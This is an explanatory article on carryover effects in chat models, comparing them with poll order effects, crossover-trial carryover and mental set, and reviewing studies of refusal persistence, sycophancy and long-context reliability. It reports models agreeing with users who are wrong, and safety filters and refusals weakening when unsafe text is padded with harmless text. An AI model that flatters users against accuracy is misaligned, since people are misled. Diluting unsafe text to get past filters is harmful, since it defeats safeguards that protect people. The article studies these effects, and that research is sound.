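# How earlier conversation turns change a language model's later answers: shortcuts, sycophancy and weaker safeguards

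## How a chat model reads a conversation, and what order and carryover effects are

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained further to answer people in conversation. Its answers can depend on earlier messages, so the same arithmetic problem may get one reply at the start of a conversation and another after twenty messages about something else. This is mostly useful, because a conversation has to build on what was already said. It becomes a problem when earlier messages lead the model to reason less, repeat a mistake, agree with a user who is wrong, or help with something it would otherwise refuse.

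Much of the vocabulary comes from pollsters, drug researchers and psychologists, who met a similar problem in people long before chat models existed. A few other terms are specific to chat models. A turn is one message, from the user or the model. The history is all the turns before the question under study. The context is all the text the model reads before it replies: the history, the current message and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

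### The model rereads the transcript

A chat model keeps no memory between replies. When a user sends a second message, the application passes the model the first message, the model's answer and the second message, and the model reads all three as if for the first time. By the user's tenth message, the model is reading nineteen messages, including its own nine earlier answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, meaning that the programmer sends the full history with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes OpenAI's requests the same way.

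Both companies also offer to store the conversation, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The model still receives the old turns, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text in a stored chain of responses as input again.

A little notation makes the arrangement exact. Write s for the system prompt, u₁, u₂, u₃ for the user's messages and a₁, a₂ for the model's answers so far. The third answer is a random draw from a probability distribution over possible replies:

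p(a₃ | s, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

The bar means "given". If the model gets the same third question with no earlier turns, the distribution is p(a₃ | s, u₃). This is the fresh-context baseline, which most experiments on this subject use for comparison.

The model's own answers, a₁ and a₂, are in the same list as everything else. A label marks them as the model's, but the label is also text, and the programmer controls it. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and gives an example in which the programmer has written Claude's greeting. The model has no separate record of the answers it generated, so it can't check the transcript against one. If its first answer contained an error, the input at every later turn includes that error, labeled as the model's own and not marked as wrong.

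Many models now write out private reasoning before they answer, and some setups include that reasoning in the history on later turns, so the history can contain more than the user sees. The context window limits how much text one request can contain. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the application has to drop or condense part of it, and the model reads only the shortened version.

### What training contributes

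A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but the model can still pick up a pattern from its context. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French, even though nobody asked for a translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each worked example a shot. The model can also pick up patterns from bad examples, such as a run of careless answers earlier in the conversation.

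Models learn to refuse requests in a later stage of training. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it continues any other text. Developers therefore train it on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, and they reward it for declining harmful requests. Refusal is one kind of safeguard, which is any trained behavior or added system that keeps a model from giving harmful answers. Another kind is a separate program that screens messages. Training a model to refuse produces a tendency, spread through its weights, that the whole context can influence. A request that the model refuses in a fresh context may therefore get a different response after a long history.

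People often like replies that agree with them, so a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to agree when it should not. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A conversation gives the model plenty to agree with, because every opinion the user has voiced stays in the context.

### Question order in opinion polls

On September 6 and 7, 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton and Al Gore were "honest and trustworthy". Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. The pollster David Moore included the experiment in a 2002 review, and *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the figures. When the question came first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When it came second, Clinton rose to 57%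 and Gore fell to 60%, which narrowed the gap between them from 18 points to 3. With about 500 people in each half, each shift has a standard error of roughly three points, so chance alone would not usually produce shifts of seven and eight points.

This is an order effect, a change in answers caused by the order in which the same questions are asked. The poll suggests that people partly make up their answer on the spot, with the previous question still in mind. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, point out that if people held fixed opinions, those who thought Clinton honest would form one set and those who thought Gore honest another, and asking about Gore could not change who belonged to the first set.

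The pairs of answers give a closer view. These are the shares among people who said yes or no to both questions, from Wang and Busemeyer:

| | Both honest | Only Gore | Only Clinton | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton question first | 49% | 18% | 4% | 29% |
| Gore question first | 56% | 20% | 3% | 21% |

In either order, about 78% gave the two men the same verdict, but that verdict was more often yes when the more trusted man came first.

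Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* calls this an assimilation effect, where the order of two questions brings their answers closer together. In a contrast effect, the order drives the answers further apart. Gallup found a contrast effect in March 1995 when it asked the honesty question about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, the share saying yes for Gingrich fell from 48% when he came first to 41% when he came second, while Dole's share rose from 69% to 71%, so the gap widened from 21 points to about 31. The wording was the same as in the Clinton and Gore poll but the effect ran the other way, so knowing that an earlier question matters is not enough to predict the direction of its effect.

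Question order can also affect mainly one of the two answers. Moore, in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of people asked first about the Bush administration said it had done all that could be expected to prevent terrorist attacks. When the same question about the Clinton administration came first, 35% said this about Bush. Answers about Clinton barely depended on the order. Moore guesses that any mention of Clinton already called Bush to mind, so people compared the two even without being asked to.

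Order effects don't always appear. In *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions, about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no evidence that the order of the questions changed the answers.

In another Gallup poll, from 1999, interviewers asked whether the banned baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Before each question, they read out why the player was banned. Support for each player was about 12 points lower when his question came second. Wang and Busemeyer note that people reaching the second question had already answered a question and heard an extra piece of information. Either could have affected their answer. A chat history also combines these two possible influences, since it contains both what the user told the model and what the model answered.

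### Carryover in medical trials

An order effect is a pattern in the results that doesn't by itself show its cause. One possible cause is what medical researchers call carryover. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments, some in the order A then B and others B then A, so that each person serves as their own comparison. Carryover happens if the first treatment is still acting when the second begins.

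Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) give a small invented example in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Five people take A first and average 30.6 on A and 21 on B, a difference of 9.6. Five others take B first and average 7.8 higher on A than on B. The trial's estimate is the average of the two differences, 8.7. Those figures assume no carryover. Suppose instead that B is a placebo and that four points of A's effect carry over into the second period. The first group then averages 25 on B, so its difference drops to 5.6 and the trial's estimate to 6.7. The second group's difference stays at 7.8, because a placebo has little effect to carry over.

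The usual remedy is a washout period, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Its length depends on the treatment; for a drug, researchers can estimate it from the half-life. Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, discuss a harder case, the effect of exercise on blood sugar. A bout of exercise improves the muscles' response to insulin for 24 to 48 hours, so a test on the first day of a new routine partly measures the effect of the old one. Researchers can insert a gap or discard the first day's results. But leaving a sick patient untreated to get a clean measurement may be unethical, and the effects of some treatments, such as vaccination, never wash out.

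Researchers often neglect carryover. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure, and found that 12 discussed it. Only 34 reported a washout period, and another 35 had none and didn't explain why.

For chat models, a carryover effect can be defined slightly differently, as a change in a later answer caused by the content of earlier turns when the later question stays the same. Testing for one does not require asking two questions in swapped order, but it does require ruling out other differences between an early question and a late one, such as the amount of text that comes before it. This takes more careful measurement than comparing two averages.

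### Luchins's water jars

Polls and drug trials show that earlier events can alter a later result, but they are less useful for understanding effort. The best comparison for effort is an experiment on mental set that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Mental set, which German-speaking psychologists call *Einstellung*, is the habit of solving a problem in a familiar way when a better way is available.

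Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. For example, if jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, they can get 100 units by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C, or 127 − 21 − 6 = 100). People first did five practice problems that could all be solved with this formula. They then got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, with a target of 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does filling A and pouring off C once (23 − 3 = 20). Most of the people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while nearly everyone in a comparison group that had skipped the practice found the short one.

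So far the habit only adds some extra pouring. Another problem in the series, which DePaul University's *The water jar problem* reproduces, has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The formula gives 42, which is wrong, while A − C gives 25. Luchins used problems of this kind to see who could drop the habit, and many could not. In one class of 98 schoolchildren, working under time pressure and told that the results would count toward their grades, three solved this problem. When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half switched to the simplest solution on the remaining problems.

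The practiced method is longer than the alternative, but reusing it saves people the search for a method. The corresponding behavior in a chat model is shortcut answering, which means reusing an earlier answer or answering with less reasoning or checking than the model gives the same question in a fresh context. As with the jars, a shortcut may still produce the right result. Scoring only final answers would therefore reveal the shortcut on the 28, 76 and 3 problem but not on the 23, 49 and 3 one.

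### Where the comparison with people fails

A model doesn't get bored or tired by the fiftieth question of a survey, as a person might. Its weights are the same as they were at the first question, so if its answers have gotten worse, the cause is somewhere in the context. The resemblance between a model's behavior and a person's may also be superficial. Calling a model's repeated mistake a mental set names the pattern but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

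The larger difference is that an experimenter can delete a model's conversation history and ask again, and the model retains no trace of the first attempt. A fresh context is therefore a complete washout, with no waiting period and no harm to patients. Gallup could ask each person the Clinton question either first or second, but not both, so it needed two groups and could compare only their averages. Its standard practice of rotating the questions spreads the bias evenly, as Pew Research Center says of randomizing in general, but does not remove the influence of one question on the next.

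The experimenter can also replace the history. The same question can follow an unrelated chat, a correct earlier answer, an incorrect one, or the same incorrect one under the user's label. Giving a model earlier turns that it did not write, which it then reads as its own, goes by the name of prefilling. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an unfinished last message that the model must continue. Its newer models reject those, but programmers can still write the earlier turns.)

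This control has limits. A model's replies are random draws, so one answer under each history proves little. Similarly, Konigorski and colleagues note that trying each treatment once cannot establish how a particular patient responds, so the researcher has to repeat the switch several times. Repetition is easy with a model, but private reasoning is a harder obstacle. OpenAI returns it to programmers in encrypted form by default, so an experimenter can insert a wrong answer into the model's earlier turns but cannot write the hidden reasoning that would have come before it in a real conversation.

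## Telling carryover apart from topic, length and repeated chances

A chat model that has just refused a request often refuses the next one as well. This may be carryover, meaning that the first refusal influenced the second, or the two requests may be so similar that the model would have refused either one in a fresh context. The transcript looks the same in both cases.

The exact definition compares one question under two histories. Write u for the question, s for the system prompt, h and h′ for the two histories, and y for some feature of the answer, such as being a refusal. The comparison is

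P(y | s, h, u) − P(y | s, h′, u)

An empty h′ is the fresh-context baseline, but comparing h with it mixes the effect of the earlier turns' content with the effect of their length. Strictly, carryover is only the part due to content, and using an h′ of the same length as h helps to isolate it. The choice of h′ can change the result because a neutral history is not equivalent to no history. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put the same final request to nine commercial models and found that all nine were less likely to comply after one harmless exchange than with no earlier turns.

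The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that in the simplest crossover trial, with two treatments and two periods, researchers can't use statistics to distinguish carryover from a treatment that works differently in the second period. Ordinary chat logs have a similar weakness because a late question comes after more text and more earlier answers, and often concerns a different topic from the early ones.

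Harmful carryover can be confused with the effects of runs of similar questions, context length, the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation, and reasonable updating on new information.

### Measuring persistence from turn to turn

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly three behaviors persist during a conversation: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal and sycophancy. It uses two sets of questions for each behavior. The factual questions come from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the requests that might call for refusal come from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. In one sycophancy set, the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer, and the model counts as sycophantic if it agrees. In the other, the user gives the right answer but apologizes for being "usually wrong", and the model counts as sycophantic if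 it doesn't confirm the answer.

To make the conversations coherent, the researchers sorted each dataset so that each question was followed by the most similar one remaining, then drew runs of consecutive questions. They generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset. Here and in the calculations below, a turn is one question and its answer. Each conversation opened with a worked example of a good answer, which in the refusal sets was a refusal. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, three fairly small models with published weights. The researchers labeled the answers by matching text, for instance by searching for "I cannot", and a manual check of 900 labels found 6.5% of them wrong on average.

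They then treated the labels as a Markov chain with two states, behavior present and behavior absent. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. On SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models, the next answer after a refusal was also a refusal 90% of the time, and the next answer after a non-refusal was also a non-refusal 67% of the time. These two probabilities add up to 1.57, which is the trace of the transition matrix, the two-by-two table of the chain's probabilities.

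A trace of 1 means that the previous turn makes no difference. For example, a model that refused 73% of requests whatever came before would refuse 73% of the time after a refusal and answer 27% of the time after an answer, and those add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal and the rate after a non-refusal. On SORRY-Bench, those rates were 90% and 33%, a gap of 0.57. In a Markov chain, the gap is multiplied by 0.57 with each further turn. After two turns, the refusal rates would be 84% and 52%, a gap of about 0.32, and after five the gap would be 0.06.

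The trace was 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer, the other refusal set. For sycophancy, it was 1.33 toward the unsure user and 1.14 toward the confident one. It was about 1.12 on both sets of factual questions. Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal carries over most and hallucination least.

They also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, but left out refusal because the companies' own filters could interfere. The traces for factual questions ranged from 1.02 to 1.14. For the unsure user, they were 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude. For the confident user, they were 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude, so Claude's tendency to agree with a confident user who was wrong showed no dependence on the previous turn.

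### Runs of similar questions

A trace above 1 shows that one answer helps to predict the next, which can happen without any influence between them. Imagine a model that ignores its history completely. Half of its conversations are about topics on which it refuses 90% of requests, and the other half are about topics on which it refuses 30%. Out of 100 pairs of consecutive turns from each half, these are the expected counts:

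| | Refuse, refuse | Refuse, answer | Answer, refuse | Answer, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% topics | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 30% topics | 9 | 21 | 21 | 49 |
| Together | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |

After a refusal, the model refuses again in 90 of 120 cases (75%). After an answer, it answers again in 50 of 80 cases (62.5%). The trace, which is the sum of these two rates, is 1.375 even though there is no carryover, because the earlier refusal is evidence of which kind of conversation this is.

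A different mixture nearly reproduces the figures measured on SORRY-Bench. Suppose three quarters of conversations have a constant refusal rate of 95% and the rest have a constant rate of 20%. A refusal then follows a refusal 90% of the time and an answer follows an answer 68% of the time, so the trace is 1.58. The measured figures were 90%, 67% and 1.57. The trace therefore can't rule out that the three models ignored their history, though this match doesn't prove that they did.

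The sorting makes this explanation plausible. For example, Qwen answered a question from Do-Not-Answer about how the company Bloomberg secures its data. The questions most similar to it are probably also mild ones about corporate security, which Qwen would probably answer in a fresh context too.

Economists faced the same problem when they asked why people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished true from spurious state dependence and illustrated both with people drawing red and black balls from urns. In true state dependence, the counterpart of carryover, the outcome itself changes later chances, as when everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls. Spurious state dependence can arise when the urns never change but differ from person to person, so that a red draw only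 suggests an urn with many red balls, as in the example of the 90% and 30% topics. Heckman also described urns in which some of the balls are swapped at random after every draw, whatever color was drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affects any other.

The urns with randomly swapped balls are probably the closest match to a sorted list of questions, where the topic drifts a little at each step. They also fit another result from Simhi and colleagues, who found that the previous turn was a much better predictor than the turns before it, though the second and third turns back still helped. Fixed differences between conversations would not make predictive power drop so steeply. In the example above, the chance of a refusal is 37.5 points higher if the last turn was a refusal instead of an answer. When the last turn was a refusal, the same difference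 at the turn before it raises the chance by almost as much, 36 points. Both a drifting topic and real carryover can produce the steep drop.

In Heckman's data on married women's employment, past work affected later work among women past their childbearing years. But methods that accounted poorly for differences between the women overstated this effect "dramatically". Separating the two explanations remains difficult in economics, and *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) calls it "nontrivial".

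### Shuffled topics and repeated questions

In the first of two checks, Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbors were no longer related. The average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the two refusal traces fell from 1.57 to 1.09 and from 1.59 to 1.04. The models still refused about three quarters of the SORRY-Bench requests, but the refusals mostly stopped coming in runs.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that carryover needs a coherent conversation. They may be right, since a refusal about weapons could influence the next answer about weapons but not one about taxes. However, if similar questions had produced most of the runs, shuffling would have broken them up in the same way. The result is compatible with a lot of topic-specific carryover or with very little carryover of any kind.

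The second check held the question fixed. Using Llama-3.1 alone, the researchers cut each dataset to 200 questions so that the same ones would recur in different conversations. They kept the questions that had come at least once after a turn with the behavior and at least once after a turn without it, and compared the answers. Adding each pair of figures gives a number that can be set beside the earlier traces:

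| | Related questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama-3.1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, unsure user | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The published table for this check seems to have its row labels swapped. On Natural Questions, it lists the chance of a wrong answer after another wrong answer as 29%, while the main results list it as 74%. In all six datasets, the larger figure is in the opposite row from the main results. The swap doesn't affect the sums.

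All six sums are above 1, so some carryover probably remains when the question stays the same, but it is much smaller than the original refusal traces suggest. The ranking also changes, because the sum for refusal on Do-Not-Answer drops almost to 1 while the sum for sycophancy toward the confident user barely changes. Part of this may come from using one model instead of three, and the selected questions may not be typical. Simhi and colleagues give no margins of error, and an excess of 0.03 from such a small pool of questions could easily be chance.

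Even here, the histories differ in more than the model's last answer. Requests the model refuses are usually more harmful than those it answers, and the earlier request itself could influence the next reply. Both effects count as carryover, and experiments that edit a single earlier answer can isolate the effect of the model's own words. The study also has no fresh-context baseline, so it can't show whether the conversations raised or lowered the overall rate of any behavior.

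A simpler count gives firmer evidence that the history mattered. The models always produced the most probable next token, so an identical context should produce an identical answer. Yet Llama-3.1 showed the behavior in one conversation and not in another for 9% to 33% of the questions that came up more than once in the sorted conversations, depending on the dataset. In shuffled conversations the range was 8% to 25%. The earlier turns changed those answers, but the count can't show whether this was because of their content, their length, or the model repeating its previous behavior.

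### Angles between internal states

Simhi and colleagues also compared hidden states in the three open models. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a model uses to represent what it is processing at each step, and you can think of it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers took the hidden state at the start of each answer, from a layer about 85% of the way through the model. They averaged these arrows separately for turns with and without the behavior, then measured the angle between the two averages.

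The angles between the two states were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, wider angles were associated with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). When the behavior changed from one turn to the next, the hidden state rotated through only 77% of the angle on average, as if part of the earlier state remained. The researchers call this a geometric trap, meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to move between them.

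The shuffled conversations count against that explanation. Shuffling hardly changed the angles (on SORRY-Bench, Llama's went from 67 to 69 degrees), but the traces fell nearly to 1 and the correlation disappeared. A wide angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in one state. It may simply mean that refusing is a distinct kind of response, while wrong answers have many causes and less in common. The rotations may also be incomplete because two similar questions should produce similar hidden states, whatever the model answered the first time. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't establish a cause.

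### The length of the context

Length can change answers even when the added text has no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that inserting blank space between a problem and its question usually lowered accuracy, even when the models could still recite the problem word for word. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that padding also shifted the refusal rates of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in unpredictable ways. Researchers who compare refusals at the start and end of a long conversation could mistake such a shift for carryover.

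Adding harmless text to an unsafe passage increases the total length and also reduces the share of the text that is unsafe. *LongGuard* (2026) tested filters that screen text for harmful content. The filters caught 76% of unsafe samples at about 250 tokens (words or parts of words), but 25% when harmless text brought the total to 32,000 tokens. When repeated copies of the unsafe passage made up the same length, the filters caught about 67%. Most of the loss therefore came from the small share of unsafe text, and less from the number of tokens.

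Giving the model equally long histories removes length from the comparison. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task in which the model looks up a number at each turn and adds it to a running total. They wrote the earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, which they attribute to length. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. Since the length had not changed, that further drop is carryover. The Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this further drop.

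In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This also shortened the history, so in another version they repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations they compared, the short version raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full-length version raised it by 0.068. Shortening the history therefore can't account for the improvement. The effect was modest, and over all 2,973 replayed conversations the short version raised scores by only 0.027.

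### More chances to fail

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of turns, whatever has happened before. Its chance of completing 20 turns without one is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer. The model is no worse at the twentieth turn than at the first, and there is no carryover. In general, with a failure rate p and n independent turns, the chance of at least one failure is

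1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 20 turns is 18%. At 3% per turn, it is 46%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, plots curves for rates of 1%, 3% and 5% and stresses that the result depends on how the attempts are related. For example, if 5% of conversations fail at every turn and the rest never fail, the average failure rate per turn is 5%, but only 5% of conversations contain a failure, however long they last.

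Carryover can even lower this kind of total. If the average failure rate stays at 5% but failures persist as strongly as refusals seemed to on SORRY-Bench, with a gap of 0.57, the failures cluster in fewer conversations. The chance of at least one failure in 20 turns then drops from 64% without carryover to 37%. A high total is therefore poor evidence of carryover, and a low one doesn't rule it out.

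The share of conversations without an error falls over time whether the error rate is constant or rising. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore uses a more useful measure, the hazard, which is the failure rate at each turn among conversations that have not yet failed. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to keep a 400-step ledger and flag any record it had already seen. The hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, so the extra errors did not come only from having more chances to fail.

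The rise in errors still doesn't establish carryover, because the questions had changed. A record can repeat one from 300 steps earlier only after step 300, and many of the late errors involved these distant repeats. When records had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it wrongly flagged new records as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second. Serval notes that the design can't separate the effects of time, context length and the number of records to remember.

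The hazard can also fall when no conversation is becoming safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant 10% chance of failing at each turn and the other half never fail. The hazard is then 5% at the first turn and 2.6% at the eleventh, because it covers only conversations that haven't failed yet, and by then most of those that could fail already have.

*TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they planned to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. With three independent chances at the first-turn rate, about 60% of conversations would contain one. The rate was also higher in later turns, at 63.0% in the second and 53.1% in the third, so repeated chances alone can't explain the result. But the later messages were follow-ups, which may have been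 more likely to draw unsafe guidance in any context. Measuring carryover would require giving the model the same follow-up after a different history, with enough background for the message to make sense.

### Reasonable updating

Unlike the other three lookalikes, reasonable updating fits the definition of carryover, because the content of earlier turns changes the answer. But a good model should update this way. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the model's next antibiotic suggestion ought to change.

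Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a claim should change the model's probabilities. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. The user then says the answer is B. If the user is right about such questions 60% of the time, the odds for B go up by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5. That raises B's chance from 20% to 27%, so the model should still answer A. If the claim instead comes from a reference work that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 95/5, or 19. That raises B's chance to 83%, so the model should switch to B.

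*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy by comparing a model's change of belief with the change Bayes' rule would give, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, likewise argue that an update should be judged by the support available at the time. By that test, it is reasonable for a model to follow strong evidence to a wrong answer, but not to give in to a bare assertion, even one that turns out to be true.

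One study tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions with an added claim in favor of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose, as they should under Bayes' rule. They also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify.

A model that resists the user may also just tend to keep its first answer, even when that answer is wrong. In another test, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. A test that measured only resistance to users would favor Opus 5 and miss how often it rejected well-supported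 corrections.

Comparing two versions of a conversation that contain the same facts can control for new information. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 48 math problems whose details the user revealed one turn at a time. Three models answered at every turn, once with their own earlier replies in the context and once in a new conversation without them. Because the user's facts were the same in both versions, any difference in the final answers would come from the earlier replies and the space they took up.

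Refusals are harder to judge because a user's earlier requests are evidence of what the user wants. In the SORRY-Bench conversations, one user makes a long series of questionable requests. A model that becomes more cautious about a borderline request after three plainly harmful ones may be using that evidence well, or it may be repeating its last response. A researcher would have to vary the user's earlier requests and the model's earlier refusals separately to find out which.

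## How a model's own earlier answers pull its later judgments

Carryover is simplest to study in conversations where the user only asks questions and never argues, because user pressure can't be the reason one answer changes the next. Experiments of this kind find that earlier answers often affect later ones, but the next answer moves away from the earlier one at least as often as it moves toward it.

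### The QQ equality

Question order moved both men's ratings in the Clinton and Gore poll, but the share of people who gave them different verdicts stayed at about 22%. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, uses the poll to introduce a wider regularity. Write p_AB for the probabilities when question A comes first and p_BA for those when B comes first. The regularity is then

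p_AB(A yes, B no) + p_AB(A no, B yes) = p_BA(A yes, B no) + p_BA(A no, B yes)

This is the QQ ("quantum question") equality, which Wang and Busemeyer derived from a theory of judgment that uses mathematics from quantum physics. Under the equality, question order can change how many people say yes to each question, but the share of mixed answers must be the same in both orders.

Probability theory doesn't force the two sides of the equality to match, because they come from different groups of people. Yet they match closely in 72 datasets, most of them national surveys. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) reports that the national surveys had 651 to 3,006 people each. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so researchers can't tune it to fit the data.

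A much simpler process satisfies the equality too, as Kang proves. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. The chance of a mixed pair is then

(1 − r) × [P(A yes) × P(B no) + P(A no) × P(B yes)]

which is the same in either order. Take the first-position ratings from the poll, 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, and set r to 0.4. The formula for the second position, r times the other man's rating plus (1 − r) times his own, gives 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore. Gallup measured 57% and 60%.

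The match is partly luck. The same process predicts 30% mixed answers rather than the observed 22%, probably because people's views of a president and his vice president were linked before anyone asked. Under simple repetition, order effects should also grow with the gap between the two ratings, but in the human surveys they don't. Still, the example shows that data can satisfy the QQ equality without being produced by a quantum-like process.

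### An audit of one language model

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with published weights. Of the 18 question pairs, ten came from real surveys, three were survey pairs with the names swapped, and five were new. Kang read the model's probabilities for the first answer, wrote each possible answer into the conversation history in turn, and read the probabilities for the second question. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the other order, which gives both sides of the equation without random sampling. The equality failed for 13 pairs and held to within two percentage points for the other five.

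These verdicts are hard to interpret because, in 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one option more than 99% of the probability at most of the points Kang measured. A poll produces intermediate percentages because people differ, but a model that is nearly certain of every answer is more like one respondent than a population. The share of mixed answers is then often close to 0% or 100%, so one flipped answer can turn a perfect result into a total failure.

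The equality can hold exactly even when question order has a large effect. In one pair of questions, changing the order moved the "yes" rate for both by 39 percentage points. The equality still held because the two answers always matched in either order, which kept the share of mixed answers at zero.

For four of the 13 pairs in which the model had to reply with the letter A or B, the verdict also changed when Kang swapped the letters assigned to the options. In one pair from a 1997 survey, swapping the letters alone moved the difference between the two sides of the equation from −0.56 to +0.92. Asking the model to play a survey respondent changed many of its answers, but seven of the eight pairs tested that way remained saturated.

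The audit therefore can't establish whether language models follow the human pattern, but it does show that order affects this model's answers. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the shifts in the two "yes" rates added up to more than 30 percentage points.

### Long runs of yes and no

People who use models as judges often put many items into one conversation because it costs less than starting a new one for each item. For example, a model might reject nearly all of ten pieces of code and then review an eleventh. In *AMEL* (accumulated message effects on large language model judgments), Temkit (2026) tested whether such a history affects the next verdict.

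The study used 12 models and 84,088 requests. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns, where a turn is one earlier item with its verdict. Temkit wrote the earlier verdicts into the history so that they were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each model judged each item ten times under each condition.

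Temkit's bias score measures the shift toward the prevailing answer in the history. It is the rise, compared with a fresh context, in the share of "yes" answers after a mostly-"yes" history, or in the share of "no" answers after a mostly-"no" or balanced history. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size, d, of −0.17, which is small by the usual conventions. Ten of the 12 models shifted by more than chance would easily explain.

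Temkit describes the result as models following their history and drifting toward "no". The definition of the score implies something different:

| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | up 11 points |
| Half and half | −0.101 | up 10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | up 5 points |

The models said "yes" more often after every kind of history, and the rise was largest after a history of mostly "no". In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a 13% probability on the code questions, and that probability rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. The same model rejected a comment calling a company terrible ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but accepted it all ten times after a mostly-"no" history.

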